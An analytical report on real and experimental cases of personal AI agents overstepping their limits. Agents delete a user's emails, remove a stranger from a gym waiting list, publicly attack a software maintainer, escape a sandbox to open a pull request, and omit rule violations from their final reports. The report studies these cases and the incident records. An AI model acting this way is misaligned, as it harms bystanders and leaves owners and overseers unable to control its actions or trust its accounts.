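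The genie comparison fits the agent's handling of the removal better than its handling of the question. A genie that took Andrew's words literally would have told him that yes, it was possible, and left the list alone. The agent treated his question as a request. It was too literal only in carrying out that request, when it ignored limits that most people would take for granted.

Schneier expects AI systems to find and exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist, and thinks defences must improve very quickly. Better defences would limit what an agent like Andrew's can do, but they wouldn't make it ask before acting. A commenter described a family friend with no background in software who was building a website to manage holiday rentals. The commenter expected such home-made sites to spread and to miss security updates. If that is right, agents will encounter more servers like the gym's, run by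 people who don't know what an authorisation check is.

### Reports after the gym case

Two later reports involve assistants that sent emails, and both give little detail. On 24 August, the OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) described a personal assistant that the company Spear Street Technology was testing privately in San Francisco. The assistant reportedly sent emails without users' consent and kept accessing inboxes after users revoked permission.

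The summary is AI-generated and leaves out what the testers had asked for, who received the emails and what the company did. Some of the emails may have been unrequested public actions. But the assistant was a company's product, and continued access to an inbox sounds more like a fault in how the product handled permissions than a result of the model's behavior. The company may also have designed the assistant to send emails without asking and explained this badly.

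The other report, Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026), relayed a user's claim on 20 September that ChatGPT had used their Gmail account to write to the FBI. If true, this would be more serious than moving someone down a waiting list, because a message to the FBI can have consequences for the sender or anyone it names. But it is still only one person's claim. A copy in the account's Sent folder would show that the email existed, and the full conversation with ChatGPT would show whether the user had asked for it, perhaps as a joke or without realising that the account was connected.

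Well-documented cases of individuals' agents acting against their owners' wishes are hard to find for September to early December 2026, though such cases may still have occurred. Attention had partly moved to the AI companies' own agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents by 26 September. A hobbyist's agent usually has no company tracing its actions and warning the people affected.

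Those people may not be able to tell that an agent was involved, either. Scott Shambaugh could read the article about himself, and Wikipedia's editors could look through TomWikiAssist's edits. But the person at the top of the gym's waiting list would have seen only that their place was gone, and might reasonably have blamed the booking software.

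## What experiments and incident records add

For most public cases, nobody has published the agent's full logs, so several explanations remain possible for each act. Researchers who run their own agents can keep every log, repeat a run many times and change one condition at a time.

### Six agents in a laboratory

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents at Northeastern University, four using the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could send email, run any command on their own rented machines, and talk to people on the chat platform Discord. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and were free to try to break them. This went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give strangers direct access to an agent's chat channels.

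The agents followed most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One gave a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine, to a researcher who wasn't its owner. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but disclosed the whole email that contained it.

After the two weeks, a researcher posing as the owner told one agent that an invented person was trying to harm him and all Jews, and instructed it to spread the word. The agent emailed its full mailing list and others. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account was suspended. Within minutes, people in the lab were asking about the message. The agent was passing on what looked like its owner's message, whereas the matplotlib agent may have come up with both its accusation and the idea of publishing it.

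Other attempts failed. Agents refused to forge the sender of an email, to pass malicious instructions to other agents and to alter stored emails.

The researchers looked for possible failures and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. One successful attempt is enough to show that a failure is possible, and testers can reword a request that an agent refuses. One tester did so until an agent had carried out every instruction the tester had planted. These results show what a determined stranger could get an agent to do, but they provide little evidence of how often an agent misbehaves unprovoked. In the hobbyists' cases, the strangers mostly sent ordinary refusals and questions.

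A few of the laboratory failures happened without much provocation, which makes them more useful for comparison. An agent told to check its email and "respond when appropriate" kept answering messages it had already answered, because it had no instruction about when to stop. Another mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare. Both cases make a software loop a more plausible explanation for Chris Boyd's 500 messages, though neither involved iMessage.

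One agent also published an account of its first week of emailing, naming six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, the agent apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher kept pressing, and the agent deleted some of its notes and agreed to leave the server. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied to the next person who wrote. The matplotlib agent made similar promises in its apology.

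### When the limits are missing

Summer Yue thought her agent had cleared out her inbox because her instruction had dropped out of its context. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure in 1,800 runs with five models. The agents did simulated jobs in 16 settings, and each job could be finished without breaking a rule. In some runs, the researchers replaced the earlier conversation with a summary that described the task but left out the prohibitions.

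When the summary omitted the limits and the software allowed a forbidden action, the agents took that action in 55% of runs in the main experiment and 62% in ten further settings. When the researchers put the limits back, the rate fell to zero. In a comparison across four settings, the rate was zero with a summary that kept the limits and 87% with one that dropped them, so shortening the conversation did not itself cause the violations. Making the task urgent had little effect on its own.

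In the mailbox setting, an agent with permission only to inspect messages or prepare changes went on to delete them. Yue's diagnosis didn't explain this step, because she had asked only for suggestions. The experiment makes her account more convincing, but the researchers removed the limits on purpose, so it doesn't show how often OpenClaw's own summaries lose them. It also doesn't explain why her agent carried on after she told it to stop.

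Telling an agent what it may do seems to matter even in short tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 coding scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Removing the sentence that stated what the agent was authorised to do raised the rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The published parts of Andrew's chat with his gym agent contain no such sentence.

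Andrew's agent may also have taken a question as an order. Lim and Neo (2026) studied this mistake, among others, in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a second model continue it in the role of the user. Testing three models in three situations produced 900 sessions. In one situation, the user asked questions, such as why some code was slow, but never requested a change. Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the model with the next-highest rate.

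Most of the overreach was slight. About seven in ten sessions got the lowest score on a scale from 1 to 10, and the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53. But Kimi K3 kept bypassing a file's write protection after a written rule forbade it, while the other two models stopped. Andrew's agent reportedly ran on a Claude model, which Lim and Neo did not test. His question was also closer to a request than "why is this slow?", so a model that passed their test might still have acted on it.

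### When the rules block the task

The agents in the study by Ying and colleagues always had a permitted way to finish. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three jobs with no permitted way to finish. In one, the agent had to shrink a collection of records below a size limit, which it could do only by deleting records under a legal hold. The correct response was to stop and report the problem.

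The researchers then made the agents more persistent by telling them to finish the job and sending them back to work up to six times when they tried to stop. Across four models, this raised the share of runs in which an agent broke a rule from 29.2% to 58.3%. For the one commercial model among them, the share rose from zero to 27.1%.

The researchers also added a simulated user who replied at each step. When the user wrote "just handle it — I trust you", agents running on three open models committed violations in 65.3% of runs, about the same as with no user. When the user instead asked whether the agent was confident in its last action, and why, the rate fell to 41.7%, though the question gave no hint about the rule. The trusting reply is much like the usual answer from the matplotlib agent's owner, "you respond, dont ask me". The experiment suggests that such replies provide almost no supervision.

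Where the rule is written also matters. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, ran twelve open models through 97 scenarios in seven simulated organisations, again with no permitted way to finish. Sometimes the user stated the rule, and sometimes it appeared only in an internal document that the agent had to read.

| | Rule stated by the user | Rule in a document |
|---|---|---|
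| Ordinary run | 4.7% broke it | 32.2% broke it |
| Persistent run | 8.5% broke it | 43.6% broke it |

In the persistent runs, 98.3% of these violations came after the rule had appeared in the model's context, and in 89% of a sample the model had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents' final reports often omitted the violation. Violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, so an owner's choice of model may matter more than anything written in the prompt.

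This matters for the public cases because matplotlib's label for beginners' tasks, Wikipedia's approval process for bots and DN42's joining guide were rules that an agent would find while working. An agent that ignored one of them may still have seen it. OpenClaw's stock rules fall between rules like these and an owner's own instructions, because the software sends them to the model as instructions but the owner didn't write them.

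Differences in the tasks probably explain why Ying and colleagues found a rate of zero, though the models and software also differed. Agents seem to respect a visible limit fairly well when they can do the job another way. Andrew's agent had no permitted way to move him up the waiting list immediately, and the matplotlib agent had no way to get its code accepted after Shambaugh closed the request. But neither had to finish, and both could have reported back to their owners. In *Unfinished-Bench* the agents couldn't ask anyone for permission, so the test was harsher than most hobbyists' setups.

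### Companies' test agents

Some of the companies' incidents in 2026 involved the same mixture of persistence and blocked tasks. Lee and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in which agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to solve security exercises, some of which may have had no solution. In another evaluation, a model was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's documentation asked for a pull request on GitHub. The model used a security flaw to escape its restricted environment and opened a public pull request. This closely resembles the hobbyists' cases. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's assessment, it had told the models that they were in a simulation, and they discounted signs that the systems were real.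 That explanation doesn't apply to the hobbyists' agents, because nobody had told them that Wikipedia's editors or the gym's members were simulated.

Shambaugh compared the attack on him with Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests. In those invented scenarios, models facing shutdown also leaked confidential information and took actions that would have killed someone. Shambaugh noted that Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely.

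Developers reported different behaviour in several 2026 models. Lim and Neo cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on a program by calling the program under another name. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. Both models pursued the user's task by means the user had not authorised. The gym agent's behaviour is much closer to this pattern than to the blackmail tests. The matplotlib agent falls between the two, because it attacked a person but was not facing a shutdown.

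### Character files and long runs

In the Moltbook experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the agent with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md used disagreeing phrases at a rate of about 11%, a third of the rate of the agent told to be contrary. They tested only one agent per character, so chance may account for part of the gap. They also cite Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, which found that agents' behaviour on Moltbook depended mainly on their character files and little on how others responded. If that is right, the matplotlib agent's time on Moltbook would have mattered mostly if the agent rewrote its character file afterwards.

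During long unattended runs, an agent may find its own things to do. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents running for 30 hours each on a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring. Nobody gave them a task, but a program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. They built towers, laid out patterns and invented sports. Some also rested, answering each prompt with a single full stop. Their SOUL.md file described them as curious and easily bored, which may partly explain the variety.

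The agents that Shapira and colleagues left alone mostly came back to ask for instructions. The automatic prompt to continue probably explains part of the difference, and an owner who schedules frequent tasks similarly prompts an agent to keep going.

The island runs also show how agents with identical files can come to behave differently. Every hour the model lost its context and kept only its notes, which it rarely deleted. One agent spent most of its time making patterns on the ground and never climbed onto a raised platform. Another recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, and later found that it could. When the researchers removed a false belief from an agent's notes, it did better on a later test. A mistaken note about a person could persist in the same way, but there was nobody else on the island, so the experiment didn't test how such an agent would treat strangers.

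None of these experiments tests the most popular explanation of the matplotlib attack, that a combative character file makes an agent attack someone who refuses its work. A fairly simple test would be to give the same model several versions of the file, have a simulated maintainer close its pull request, repeat this a few hundred times and count how often the agent attacks the maintainer.

### How the databases describe the cases

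Experiments can't show how often agents act this way outside the laboratory, so researchers turn to public collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database takes submitted reports, and its editors group those about the same event under one number. The matplotlib attack is Incident 1373, with six reports, including Shambaugh's own post. The database gives a separate number to the Ars Technica article with invented quotations, although it was part of the same affair.

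The entry lists alleged developers, deployers and victims. It names Moltbook, a social network, as a developer, and lists the agent as one of its own deployers, alongside an unknown person. The alleged victims include matplotlib's users, who never received the code. A summary of the crabby-rathbun case describes the agent's operator and model as unidentified. The categories fit one person with free software and a rented model less well than they fit a company that builds a product and sells it to another company.

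The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about an event on one page. It separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where harm might occur. *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* includes an AI-generated explanation that classes the gym case as an incident because it harmed "communities" by denying other users fair access. The page lists the harm as economic and reputational. The explanation also calls the event "misuse", which suggests that a person used the agent wrongly, but the summary above it says the agent acted autonomously. The OECD warns that these pages do not represent its official views.

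*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts incidents by what went wrong between people and the agent. It gives the matplotlib case as an example of a boundary violation, because the task was to contribute code and the agent acted on a volunteer's reputation. It puts the gym case under "no effective repair" because the agent could not restore the stranger's place. Both labels describe the events better than "misuse" does, and they can be applied without knowing what the owner privately wanted.

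Their summary of the Yue case is less careful. They write that the agent "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 emails, but the agent itself described trashing and archiving them. Anyone counting irreversible harms from such summaries would repeat the mistake.

### Why the total is unknown

Wang and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another incident collection, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They identified 695 incidents, including 242 in which an agent took the lead. Boundary violations were the most common type, at 261. These figures include companies' products and go back to 2016, so they are not a count of incidents involving hobbyists' agents. The researchers also checked a sample of 280 records that their search had skipped and found 23 that should have been included. At that rate, the search missed about 230 in all.

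Of the incidents with "agent" in the title, AIAAIC had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six appeared in both. If the two collections had found their cases independently, this overlap would allow a rough estimate of the total. AIAAIC held six of the other database's 16 cases, or 37.5%. If it also held 37.5% of all such cases, the total would be about 53. The true number is probably higher, because both collections rely on press reports and a famous story is likely to reach both, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Cases that nobody reported are missing from both collections.

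Wang and colleagues warn that the record may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news. Smaller failures may be much more common. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 498 cases of agents acting outside the scope of a task, and 276 in which they took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Many of these may have affected only the user. When strangers are affected, they and the owner may not realise that an agent was responsible.

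Owners' accounts can distort the record too. Blaming the agent can save an owner from embarrassment, and JertLinc hoped it would bring a refund. An owner who enjoys having an independent agent may also leave out the message that prompted it. Database entries can include "allegedly" or "reportedly", but they rarely contain evidence that would confirm or refute the owner's account. According to Wang and colleagues, neither database records how many steps the agent took after the last human input, whether anyone had to approve the act, or whether it could be undone.

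Even a complete list of incidents would not give an incident rate, because nobody knows how many agents are running. Shapira and colleagues put Moltbook's registered agents at 2.6 million in its first weeks, while Wilson and colleagues later reported just over 200,000 that a human had verified. Neither figure includes the many personal agents that never join Moltbook.
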